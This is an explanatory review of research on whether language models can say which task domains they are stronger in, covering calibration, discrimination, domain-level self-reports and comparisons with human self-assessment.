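# Can language models say which task domains they are stronger in? Stated strengths compared with implicit confidence

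## Domain strengths, stated confidence and implicit confidence

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and companies turn such programs into assistants that answer questions on almost any subject. Their accuracy varies by subject. A model may get 90 percent of a set of history questions right and only 60 percent of a set of mathematics questions. Knowing about that gap would help people decide which answers to check, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask the model. Whether its reply can be trusted is a question about metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking.

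A model's *domain profile* is its measured accuracy in each of several subjects or types of task. It can be compared with three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. A *domain report* is the model's reply when a researcher asks how accurate it is at history, law and mathematics in general. *Stated confidence* is its reply, such as "85 percent", when asked how sure it is of its answer to a particular question. An *implicit confidence signal* is evidence other than a statement about confidence, such as how much probability the model put on its answer or whether it gives the same answer when asked again. The three can disagree. A model could rate itself equally good at everything and claim to be sure of every answer, yet put noticeably less probability on its answers in mathematics.

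### How researchers obtain the evidence

A researcher can get a domain report just by naming the subjects and asking the model to give a percentage for each, rank them, or choose between two of them.

Requests for stated confidence differ more, mainly in their timing. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) shows the model a question and its options and asks for an "accuracy prediction" in percent before the model answers. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, waited until the model had answered, then showed it the answer it had chosen and had it pick one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated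 Metacognition*, asked for only a yes or no before the model answered. This loses degrees of confidence, but they wanted to compare models from different companies, which use number scales differently. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models trained to reason at length sometimes tried to solve it.

The most common implicit signal comes from *token probabilities*. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the model would give its answer. If B has a probability of 0.70, the model's confidence in B is 0.70. When a company does not release these probabilities, researchers can use *agreement among repeated answers* instead. They ask the same question 20 times with some randomness switched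 on, and if 18 replies agree, the confidence is 0.90, although a model can also be consistently wrong. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that in one theory of human confidence, certainty similarly arises from the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind.

Other signals are choices the model makes. A researcher can attach *stakes* to an answer by having the model wager points on it. The model may also be allowed to *opt out* of answering. Kumaran and colleagues asked their models the same four-option questions a second time, with a fifth option for not answering. With *delegating*, the model may pass a question to another model or a person, and researchers look at which questions it passes on.

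Researchers measure token probabilities and agreement from outside the model, and these measurements show at most that information about correctness is available. A well-placed refusal is stronger evidence in that the model must have used this information. But a refusal also depends on how cautious the model is, which makes it weaker evidence of confidence, since two models with identical confidence may opt out at very different rates.

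### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence in single answers can be good in two senses. The first is *calibration*, which means that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. For example, a model is calibrated at 75 percent if three quarters of the answers it gave that confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

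*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For example, if a model gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three correct answers and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones, there would be six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher number in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Subtracting 0.3 from all five numbers would change the calibration considerably but leave AUROC the same.

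Terms vary between papers. Steyvers and Peters call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for the ranking of outcomes, which is discrimination as defined above.

### Scoring a report on domains

The same distinction between overall level and ordering also applies to domain reports, where it is easier to overlook. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 in history, 0.70 in law and 0.60 in mathematics might give either of two reports.

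| | History | Law | Mathematics | Level error | Shape error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | | | |
| Report A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Report B | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The *level error* is the average amount by which a report is too high or too low. The *shape error* is what remains once that overall level is corrected: subtract from each reported figure the average of the report, subtract from each true figure the average of the truth, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets. With $\hat p_d$ for the reported and $p_d$ for the true accuracy in domain $d$, and $n$ domains, the definitions, which follow Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, are

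$$\text{level} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d (\hat p_d - p_d), \qquad \text{shape} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d \left| (\hat p_d - \bar{\hat p}) - (p_d - \bar p) \right|.$$

Report A is 0.40 too low in every domain. Its average is 0.333 and the true average is 0.733, but subtracting each average from its own set of figures leaves the same values, +0.167, −0.033 and −0.133. Report B has the right average but misses the individual domains by −0.167, +0.033 and +0.133. B's mean absolute error is less than a third of A's, yet only A shows that the model is better at history than at mathematics. Anyone who learns the model's overall accuracy can correct A by adding 0.40 to each figure, but adding a constant to B's figures would not correct them.

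Report B gives a better rough idea of how often the model errs on a mixed set of questions, but it is useless for deciding where to spend limited checking time. Since the question is whether models can say where they are *stronger*, a report's shape across domains matters most.

The level error and shape error do not add up to the mean absolute error. For example, a report of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 has a level error of −0.067 and a shape error of 0.044. Their sizes sum to 0.111, but the mean absolute error is only 0.067. So it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of a model's error to level.

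Many studies instead use the correlation between reported and true accuracies. Like shape error, it does not depend on the overall level. A scores a perfect 1, while B has no defined correlation because its figures do not vary. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, score such a constant answer as zero, and they report absolute error and signed bias separately. Unlike shape error, correlation ignores whether the reported gaps between domains are the right size. A report of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.71 correlates perfectly with the truth, but it puts the gap between history and mathematics at 6 points when the true gap is 30. Its shape error is 0.089, not much better than that of a report with no differences between domains.

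Tests only estimate a model's true accuracy. With 25 questions per subject, a measured accuracy around 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.09. By chance, a test this small would put the law score below the mathematics score roughly one time in five, making a perfect report look wrong. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given this sampling error. A correlation of 0.4 is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 but rather good if it is 0.5.

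### Why confidence in single answers is not enough

A model's confidence can be well calibrated over a whole test without showing which domains the model is stronger in. As a counterpart to Report B, suppose the model above attaches 73.3 percent confidence to every answer on a test with equal numbers of history, law and mathematics questions. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, since 73.3 percent of its answers are right. But the confidence never varies, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it gives no information about any domain.

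A model can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones within each domain and still rank the domains wrongly. Suppose it answers 90% of history questions and 60% of mathematics questions correctly. In history it gives 0.70 confidence to its correct answers and 0.50 to its wrong ones, and in mathematics it gives 0.95 and 0.90. AUROC is 1 within each subject, but average confidence is 0.68 in history and 0.93 in mathematics, which puts the two subjects in the wrong order. Calibration within every domain would guarantee the right averages, but that is a much stronger condition than calibration over a mixed test.

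In real models, a single overall figure can hide large differences between domains. Cacioli sorted 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, into six groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional questions, and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than guessing. That run covered only 981 of the questions, though the confidence intervals for the two groups do not overlap. The result should be read as an illustration, because when Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, a typical model's pattern across the six groups in one half hardly resembled its pattern in the other (the median correlation was 0.16). *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports similar variation for four models on trivia questions, with confidence least informative on science and technology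 for all four.

The domains where a model's confidence best separates its right answers from its wrong ones are also not necessarily the domains where it is most accurate. Across Cacioli's 33 models, applied and professional questions had the highest average AUROC (0.750) and the lowest average accuracy (0.828). The humanities had the highest average accuracy (0.922), with an AUROC of 0.688. Within models, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.01.

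Stated confidence and domain reports should also be kept apart because the model has different information for each. When it states its confidence, it has a specific question in front of it. When it reports on a domain, it has no question to look at and normally no record of its past results, so it must rely on whatever it has absorbed about its own abilities or those of similar programs. Researchers can average single-question confidence by subject and score the result as if it were a domain report. This comparison is useful, although the researchers do the averaging rather than the model.

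### Monitoring, control and the first studies

Psychologists first studied these problems in people. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or solving, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. *Control* is the flow in the other direction, and it starts, continues or stops an activity. Domain reports and stated confidence are evidence about monitoring. Opting out, delegating and wagering are acts of control, from which one can only infer the monitoring behind them. Nelson and Narens treated people's self-reports as data to explain, without assuming that they describe the process accurately. This caution was reasonable, because in one of their experiments, students who were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling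 it later recalled 49 percent.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three early language models matched their accuracy, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) shaped most later work with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Working at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. They then introduced two measures. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown an answer it has written and asked whether that answer is true or false. For *P(IK)*, short for "I know", they added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer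 correctly. The training target was the fraction of correct answers in 30 attempts at each question.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and then tested it on other tasks. AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing short Python programs, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing stories. On the stories, P(IK) was also uniformly far too low. They called the generalization partial. A signal like this can be useful for sorting questions within a domain and still misplace the domain relative to others, because confidence that is too high or too low throughout one domain distorts the comparison with the rest.

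Two points in that study came up again in later disputes. The researchers had also considered training the model to put its confidence into words, but early experiments did not bring the hoped-for gains on unfamiliar tasks, so they kept the extra output. P(IK) is therefore a number that researchers extract from the model, not confidence expressed in words. The researchers also acknowledged in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether the model itself knows the answer. They tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own results than the other's.

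### Three positions

*Shared difficulty* is the part of difficulty common to most models, so one model's results predict another's. The *model-specific share* is the fraction of the reliable variation in a model's results that other models' results do not explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it as $1-(r/c)^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. With $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, the share is 0.44. A model has *privileged access* if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same records cannot. Its *verbal access* is its ability to report information it holds about itself.

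One view is that models can partly report their strengths. Yin and colleagues, for instance, found that 14 of 18 models estimated their accuracy by subject better than a constant guess of 0.5 would have. Moran and Whiting hold that models have information about what language models in general can do but little about their own specific capabilities, and Blandfort and Pawar come to a similar conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues support a third view, that models hold more information than they express. They describe both stated confidence and token probabilities as "lossy readouts" of something richer inside the model.

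The first two positions disagree about whose abilities a report describes, but the third is about whether a model can put its internal information into words, so it is compatible with either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how two of the positions could both be true. In all three domains tested there, linear probes (simple predictors that researchers fit to a model's internal activity) gave better confidence estimates than the model's own words. This is evidence that the internal activity contains information that the words leave out. But the probes might be detecting difficulty that models share, in which case another model could supply the same information.

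## The case that models can report their strengths

People who think models can partly report their strengths claim only that a model's report of its stronger domains will be closer to its measured accuracies than an uninformed guess. The model could make such a report without introspection, by drawing on what it has read about the subjects, the test or earlier models, as long as the report contains usable information about its own domain profile.

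### Accuracy by subject, without a record

The most direct evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who ran 50 sessions with each of 18 models, using 25 questions from each of 20 MMLU subjects. In each session, the model answered 50 questions and gave a confidence for each answer, while a second language model played a user who commented on the answers. Every simulated user was an expert in three subjects. In those subjects, it had the answer key and was told to confirm correct answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it was told to accept correct answers and either accept wrong ones or sound unsure about them.

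After each session the researchers compared the model's measured accuracy in each subject with estimates that drew on different amounts of information:

- L0 uses no information and puts every subject at 0.5.
- L1 is the domain report. The prompt lists the subjects and asks the model for its expected multiple-choice accuracy in each, without any history.
- L2 uses the questions and the user's comments from the session. The model makes one such estimate itself, and statistical methods make several others.
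- L3 counts the verified results, so it is correct by construction.
- L4 supplies the model with its accuracies and asks it to repeat them.

The score for all of these is Capability Boundary Fidelity (CBF), which is 1 minus the mean absolute error:

$$\text{CBF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_d |\hat p_d - p_d|.$$

It covers the subjects in which the model gave at least two valid answers during the session.

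On L1, 14 of the 18 models beat the constant 0.5, and the average advantage across all 18 was 0.124. Some models did far better. The table shows eight of them. Its last two columns combine each model's answers from all 50 sessions.

| Model | Accuracy | CBF of constant 0.5 (L0) | CBF of domain report (L1) | Level error (L1) | Shape error (L1), all sessions | Shape error of a flat report, all sessions |
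|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.542 | 0.904 | −0.034 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.570 | 0.858 | −0.059 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.562 | 0.316 | −0.682 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.582 | 0.742 | −0.225 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.5% | 0.688 | 0.772 | +0.159 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 0.680 | 0.764 | +0.053 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
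| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 0.740 | 0.670 | +0.251 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 0.745 | 0.677 | +0.202 | 0.138 | 0.118 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered the same number of questions correctly, but their domain reports scored 0.858 and 0.316, respectively. Almost all of this difference comes from the overall level each model reported. Their shape errors, measured session by session, were 0.106 and 0.103, so the better-scoring report described the differences between subjects no better than the other.

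DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figures averaged about 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. Over all sessions, its shape error equals that of a flat report to three decimals. It may well have answered 0.25 for every subject, perhaps because it interpreted the words "without any interaction history or task outcomes" in the prompt to mean that it had no basis for an estimate. When Yin and colleagues asked the same model about categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, its figures and its accuracy both averaged 0.86. Its score of 0.316 probably reflects how it interpreted the prompt more than its ability to judge its strengths.

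How highly a model rates itself in a domain can also differ greatly from how confident it is in single answers. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rated itself only 0.028 too low on average across the subjects, yet it gave more than 70 percent confidence to every one of its wrong answers. A user who saw only those confidence figures would have thought the model severely overconfident.

### A flat report as the comparison

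A constant guess of 0.5 is easy to beat for a model with high accuracy. A model that answers 93 percent of questions correctly can beat it by claiming to get most questions right in every subject. Fifteen of the 18 models had an accuracy of 75 percent or more, and all of them except DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the constant. The other three had accuracies between 42 and 61 percent, where 0.5 is a decent guess, and all three did worse than the constant.

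The headline result mainly shows that strong models rate themselves above 0.5, which weak models also do. Qwen2.5-7B rated itself roughly 0.86 on average with an accuracy of 0.61, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated itself roughly 0.68 with an accuracy of 0.90.

A fairer baseline is a flat report, which gives the same accuracy for every subject, whatever that accuracy is. Its shape error is the average distance between the model's accuracy in each subject and its average accuracy over all subjects. A domain report must have a lower shape error than this to show that its differences between subjects are useful.

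Single sessions are a poor test of whether models can report their strengths. Fifty questions over 20 subjects leave two or three per subject, so the measured accuracies are noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.90 in every subject and it reports this correctly. With two questions in a subject, its measured accuracy there is 1 with probability 0.81, 0.5 with probability 0.18, and 0 with probability 0.01. The correct report will then be off by 0.162 on average, for an expected CBF of 0.838. A model with the same true accuracy that claimed 1.00 in every subject would be off by only 0.10 on average and would have an expected score of 0.90. On such short sessions, a model can therefore score higher by overstating its accuracy than by reporting it correctly. GPT-5.5's 0.858 may also be close to what a perfectly informed report would have scored.

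Combining the sessions gives between about 46 and 125 answers per subject, although these come from the same 25 questions. Yin and colleagues' main results don't compare the models' domain reports with a flat report, which gives every subject the same number. Their appendices do, because one of their statistical methods produces a flat report. The models' own reports had a lower shape error than the flat report in 5 of 18 cases, tied in one and had a higher error in 12. GPT-5.5 improved on the flat report the most, with an error of 0.042 compared with 0.051. GLM-5.1 fell furthest behind it, with an error of 0.133 compared with 0.050.

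This is bad news for the position, but it doesn't show that the reports contain no information about the order of the subjects. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the reported accuracies, $t$ that of the true ones, and $r$ the correlation between them. If one squares the differences instead of taking absolute values, the shape error of the report is

$$s^2 + t^2 - 2rst,$$

and that of a flat report is $t^2$. The model's report wins only if $r > s/(2t)$. If its differences are as wide as the true ones, it needs a correlation above 0.5. If they are twice as wide, it cannot win even with every subject in the right order. Absolute errors behave similarly. A model that ranks its subjects fairly well but exaggerates the gaps will therefore lose to a model that says the same thing about everything.

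The strongest models can easily exaggerate the differences between their subject accuracies, because the true differences on this test are so small. A report that gave every subject the same accuracy would miss GPT-5.5's measured accuracies by only 0.051 on average. Even if the model were equally good at all 20 subjects, chance would produce a spread of roughly 0.04 with 25 questions per subject, so there is hardly any real difference for it to report.

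### Other tests and new questions

Correlations would be more informative here, and some can be calculated from the figures that Yin and colleagues published for other tests. They asked eight of the stronger models about their accuracy in ten categories of MMLU-Pro and measured it with 15 questions in each. The average CBF was 0.870. The correlations between reported and measured accuracy range from −0.46 for GPT-5.5 to 0.47 for GPT-5.4-mini. Six of the eight are positive, and the average is about 0.2.

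With only fifteen questions per category, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09 across the ten categories. GPT-5.5's measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.07, so its negative correlation means little. GPT-5.4-mini is a better test because its accuracies really did differ, ranging from 0.20 to 0.73. It correctly rated chemistry lowest, and it gave its highest ratings to history and psychology, which were among its best categories. But its stated accuracy in business was 0.80, when its measured accuracy was 0.20, and its stated accuracies spanned only 14 points while its measured ones spanned 53. Its average stated accuracy was 0.77, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.5 was right far more often (0.86 against 0.51).

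The same eight models gave reports on ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation here is only about 0.07, but some of the measured accuracies look odd. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted an accuracy of 0.80 on sorting words alphabetically and scored 0.00, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93. A score of zero on such a simple task could be due to the format of the answers, because the scoring looked for a particular string in the reply.

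The average hides where the errors fall, which matters because a warning is most useful in subjects where the model is weak. Qwen-Turbo's report had a CBF of 0.949 in the model's six strongest of the original 20 subjects and 0.714 in its seven weakest. Some of this gap is expected, because sorting subjects by measured accuracy puts those where the model scored low by chance among the weakest. Even so, a user would have received the least accurate figures in the subjects where checking is most useful.

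A model's report of its stronger domains should also help predict its accuracy on new questions. Yin and colleagues tested this with six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which answered with the help of tools. As a baseline, they averaged each model's results on the first four questions in every subject and used that single number to predict its accuracy on the next four. The model's own report predicted better in only one of the six cases. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because it was based on the model's measured overall accuracy, which the model itself had to guess. But anyone who has tested a model even briefly also has such a measurement.

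The domain reports weakly support the position that models can report their strengths. Most strong models get the level roughly right, and some show signs of ordering the domains correctly. But these signs might only reflect knowledge of what is difficult for language models in general.

### Reports from a record of results

In L4, all 18 models received their accuracies and repeated them without error. This rules out the possibility that models have information about their strengths and just have trouble producing twenty sensible percentages.

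L2 is harder because the model has to work out its accuracies from the session. For 15 of the 18 models, the estimate made after reading the questions and the user's comments was worse than the domain report given with no history. GLM-5's score fell from 0.904 to 0.568, and Qwen-Plus's from 0.806 to 0.558. However, the comments provided little evidence. Outside their own subjects, the simulated users mostly asked polite follow-up questions, regardless of whether the answer was right. Using fixed rules, the researchers found a clear verdict on only 5 to 16 percent of a model's answers, or 18 to 36 percent with looser rules.

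To separate the quality of this evidence from how well models use it, Yin and colleagues gave three models a complete and correct list of results for 398 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro now scored 0.995 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.989. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835, below the 0.867 it would have got by stating its overall accuracy for every subject. When the researchers reversed 30 percent of the results at random, the two stronger models fell to 0.760 and 0.715, as expected if they were counting results. Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.886, so it probably wasn't counting them.

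The two stronger models can summarize a record almost perfectly, so their obstacle at L1 seems to be that they don't have one. This result is useful to anyone who wants a model to describe its strengths, although a program could do the counting just as well. It is weaker support for the claim that models can report their strengths, because that claim concerns what a model can report about itself without help.

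### Predicting success at single tasks

Other evidence comes from asking models about particular tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would succeed at each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. They switched off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve the task first. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could do, with an AUROC above chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The exception was Anthropic's Claude family, in which overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable.

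In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, keeping the earlier contracts and their outcomes in view so that the model could learn from experience. They paid a dollar for each success, charged a dollar for each failure, and chose tasks so that the model would be able to do half of them. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per offer. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, despite the failures they had seen. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated probabilities only a little but learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its probabilities or its decisions and roughly broke even.

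The extra profit came mostly from greater caution. AUROC improved only slightly for most models, so they had learned to take fewer contracts without becoming much better at choosing which ones. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities and some risk aversion. This partly supports the position, because it suggests that the stated probabilities reflect something the models act on.

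Getting further into a task doesn't reliably help either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 repairs to real software from SWE-Bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the problem, but AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at the first step for only four of the ten.

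Models newer than those in that study are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports true success rates on coding work of 35 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated their chances, whether they made the estimate before the work, after it or through an adversarial review of the result.

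Models' confidence errors vary with the type of task, which distorts comparisons between domains in a way that uniform overconfidence would not. Yin and colleagues recorded stated confidence on mathematical word problems, short programming problems and tool-calling tasks, in which the model must choose the right function and arguments. Of the 16 models with usable figures, 12 were overconfident on at least one of these tests and underconfident on another. GLM-5 solved 91 percent of the programming problems with an average confidence of about 42 percent, but it got only 64 percent of the tool-calling tasks right with an average confidence of about 96 percent. Anyone who used its confidence to choose between these two types of work would give it the one it does worse. The gaps depend partly on how the researchers scored the tasks and extracted the confidence, so their exact size is somewhat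 uncertain, but differences this large would outweigh most real differences in ability.

### Asking about effort and ability

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models to report. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) borrowed questions from psychological research on how people appraise situations. After each task, a model rated its confidence and six other dimensions from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, how well the model understood it and its ability to do it). The others were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The study covered 12 models and 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people.

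Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure as well as confidence did, or better. On the easier tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 10.1 points above that of confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points above it for open ones. On the harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates these gains somewhat. However, effort was the best predictor often enough, and improved predictions enough when combined with confidence, that chance is an unlikely explanation. Effort was also the least overoptimistic of the competence ratings. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem were of little use, which is some evidence that the models were not just repeating one judgment across all seven ratings.

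These are ratings of single answers, but they bear on domains more than most such ratings do, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated AUROC over a mixture of very different tasks. The AUROC therefore reflects how well a rating separates easy types of task from difficult ones, as well as right answers from wrong ones within a type. The average ratings were more optimistic on tasks where accuracy was higher. Ratings of effort were most informative for problems that needed reasoning, while ratings of confidence and ability were more informative when the model only had to recall a fact, presumably because failing to recall something takes no particular effort.

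Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the models are describing themselves or only the tasks, but they have some evidence that the ratings depend on the model. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, whereas confidence varied with size much more weakly and less consistently. Reported effort also still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for prompt and answer length and for an outside rating of the task's difficulty. Neither finding is decisive, since a large model might, for example, have learned that models like it find such problems easy.

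The same questions were also somewhat useful when asked before the task. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct 28.2 percent of the time when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose to 32.2 percent when it could decline, and to 41.5 percent when it first had to consider its effort, ability and confidence. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4 to 53.2 percent, even though its ratings had become more informative, so the benefit depends on whether a model acts on its own assessment.

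### Confidence within a domain and accuracy there

Even taken together, these results on single tasks don't show that models know which domains they are stronger in. As Cacioli's data showed earlier, how informative a model's confidence is in a domain is almost unrelated to how accurate the model is there.

When the models are taken as a group, their confidence is reliably more informative in some domains than in others. Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, and confidence was most informative on applied and professional questions every time. Formal reasoning and natural science were each among the bottom two in more than 90 percent of the draws. He suggests, but has not tested, that a professional question often depends on one specific piece of knowledge, which the model either has or lacks, while a chain of formal reasoning can look plausible at every step and still end in a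 wrong answer.

A model's AUROC can also rise without much improvement in its ability to tell when it is wrong. Cacioli took questions that an older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor answered them. Self-assessment did improve from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5. The newer model corrected 35 percent of these errors, and its confidence in the rest fell by 7.9 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a larger gain in AUROC over its predecessor, from 0.565 to 0.771, but mainly because it answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly. Its confidence in the remaining errors fell by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

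### How well people do

Models should not have to meet a standard of self-knowledge that people do not meet. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with objective measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 and averaged 0.29. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32. People rated specific abilities more accurately than broad ones.

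The average correlation of 0.29 for people is close to the roughly 0.2 for the eight models on MMLU-Pro, but the two measure different things. The human studies mostly compare people with each other, testing, for example, whether those who think they are good at languages do better than those who don't. The equivalent test for models is whether those that claim higher accuracy are more accurate. For the 18 models in Yin and colleagues, adding each model's level error to its accuracy gives roughly the average accuracy it claimed. The correlation between claimed and actual accuracy is then about 0.1, or about 0.3 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These numbers are very rough because there are so few models, and they mainly show that a low correlation would not set models apart from people.

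The human results also suggest why some abilities are easier to judge than others. *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people judged their language skills quite accurately and their nonverbal skills worst. Zell and Krizan attribute this to feedback, since speakers soon notice when nobody understands them, but people are rarely told how well they read faces. A model that reports its strengths by domain without a history has no such feedback. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro described their strengths almost perfectly once they had a full and correct record, so the same explanation may apply to them.

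## The case that models describe what is hard for any model

A language model that says it is better at psychology than at abstract algebra may well be right, but the same may be true of almost every language model. If so, the model could make this claim without knowing anything specific to itself. A model trained on text about what AI systems can and cannot do could describe the typical model in the first person, and the description would be correct wherever the model resembles the typical one.

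To support this view, the evidence has to show that a model predicts its own results no better than other models predict them, not just that its domain reports are often wrong.

### How to test for self-knowledge

Suppose models A and B each predict which questions both of them will answer correctly. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean better predictions.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
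|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A predicts itself better than it predicts B, which looks like self-knowledge. However, B predicts A better than A does. B also predicts itself better than A predicts it, but that is no sign of self-knowledge either, because B is the better predictor of both models. A's results are just easier to predict than B's, whoever does the predicting. A fair measure has to remove both effects. If $s_{AB}$ is the score of A predicting B, the self-advantage is

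$$\frac{s_{AA}+s_{BB}}{2}-\frac{s_{AB}+s_{BA}}{2},$$

which is zero in this example.

Researchers can also ask the same model which domains it is stronger in, and then which domains AI systems in general are stronger in. If both answers fit the model's results equally well, asking about the model itself did not make the answer more accurate. This test is weaker on its own, since a model might answer the general question by using itself as the example.

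In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the first kind of test on two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each model on roughly 10,000 MMLU questions, with a record of whether the target model had answered each one correctly. Each model then predicted the target's success on about 3,500 new questions.

When the models could see the answers they were judging, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. Qwen gets 83.5 percent of MMLU right and Llama 78.3 percent, so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong. When the researchers hid the answers, Qwen's advantage disappeared. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. The two were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness.

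The comparison without answers is less informative than it looks. Llama gets about 78 percent of the questions right, so predicting success every time would also have scored about 78 percent. Neither model showed any ability on this measure to pick out Llama's failures, so a difference between them was unlikely to show. The training may also have taught both models the same patterns in Llama's record, leaving little for self-knowledge to add.

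Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence for shared difficulty. They trained a single predictor, a version of Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted the original Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.876 against 0.853). The general predictor had eight times as many training examples as each specific one, but seven eighths of them concerned other models, and they still helped. Part of what it learned was how to judge whether an answer is right. But even without seeing the answers, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the specific predictors, which suggests that the models tend to fail on the same questions.

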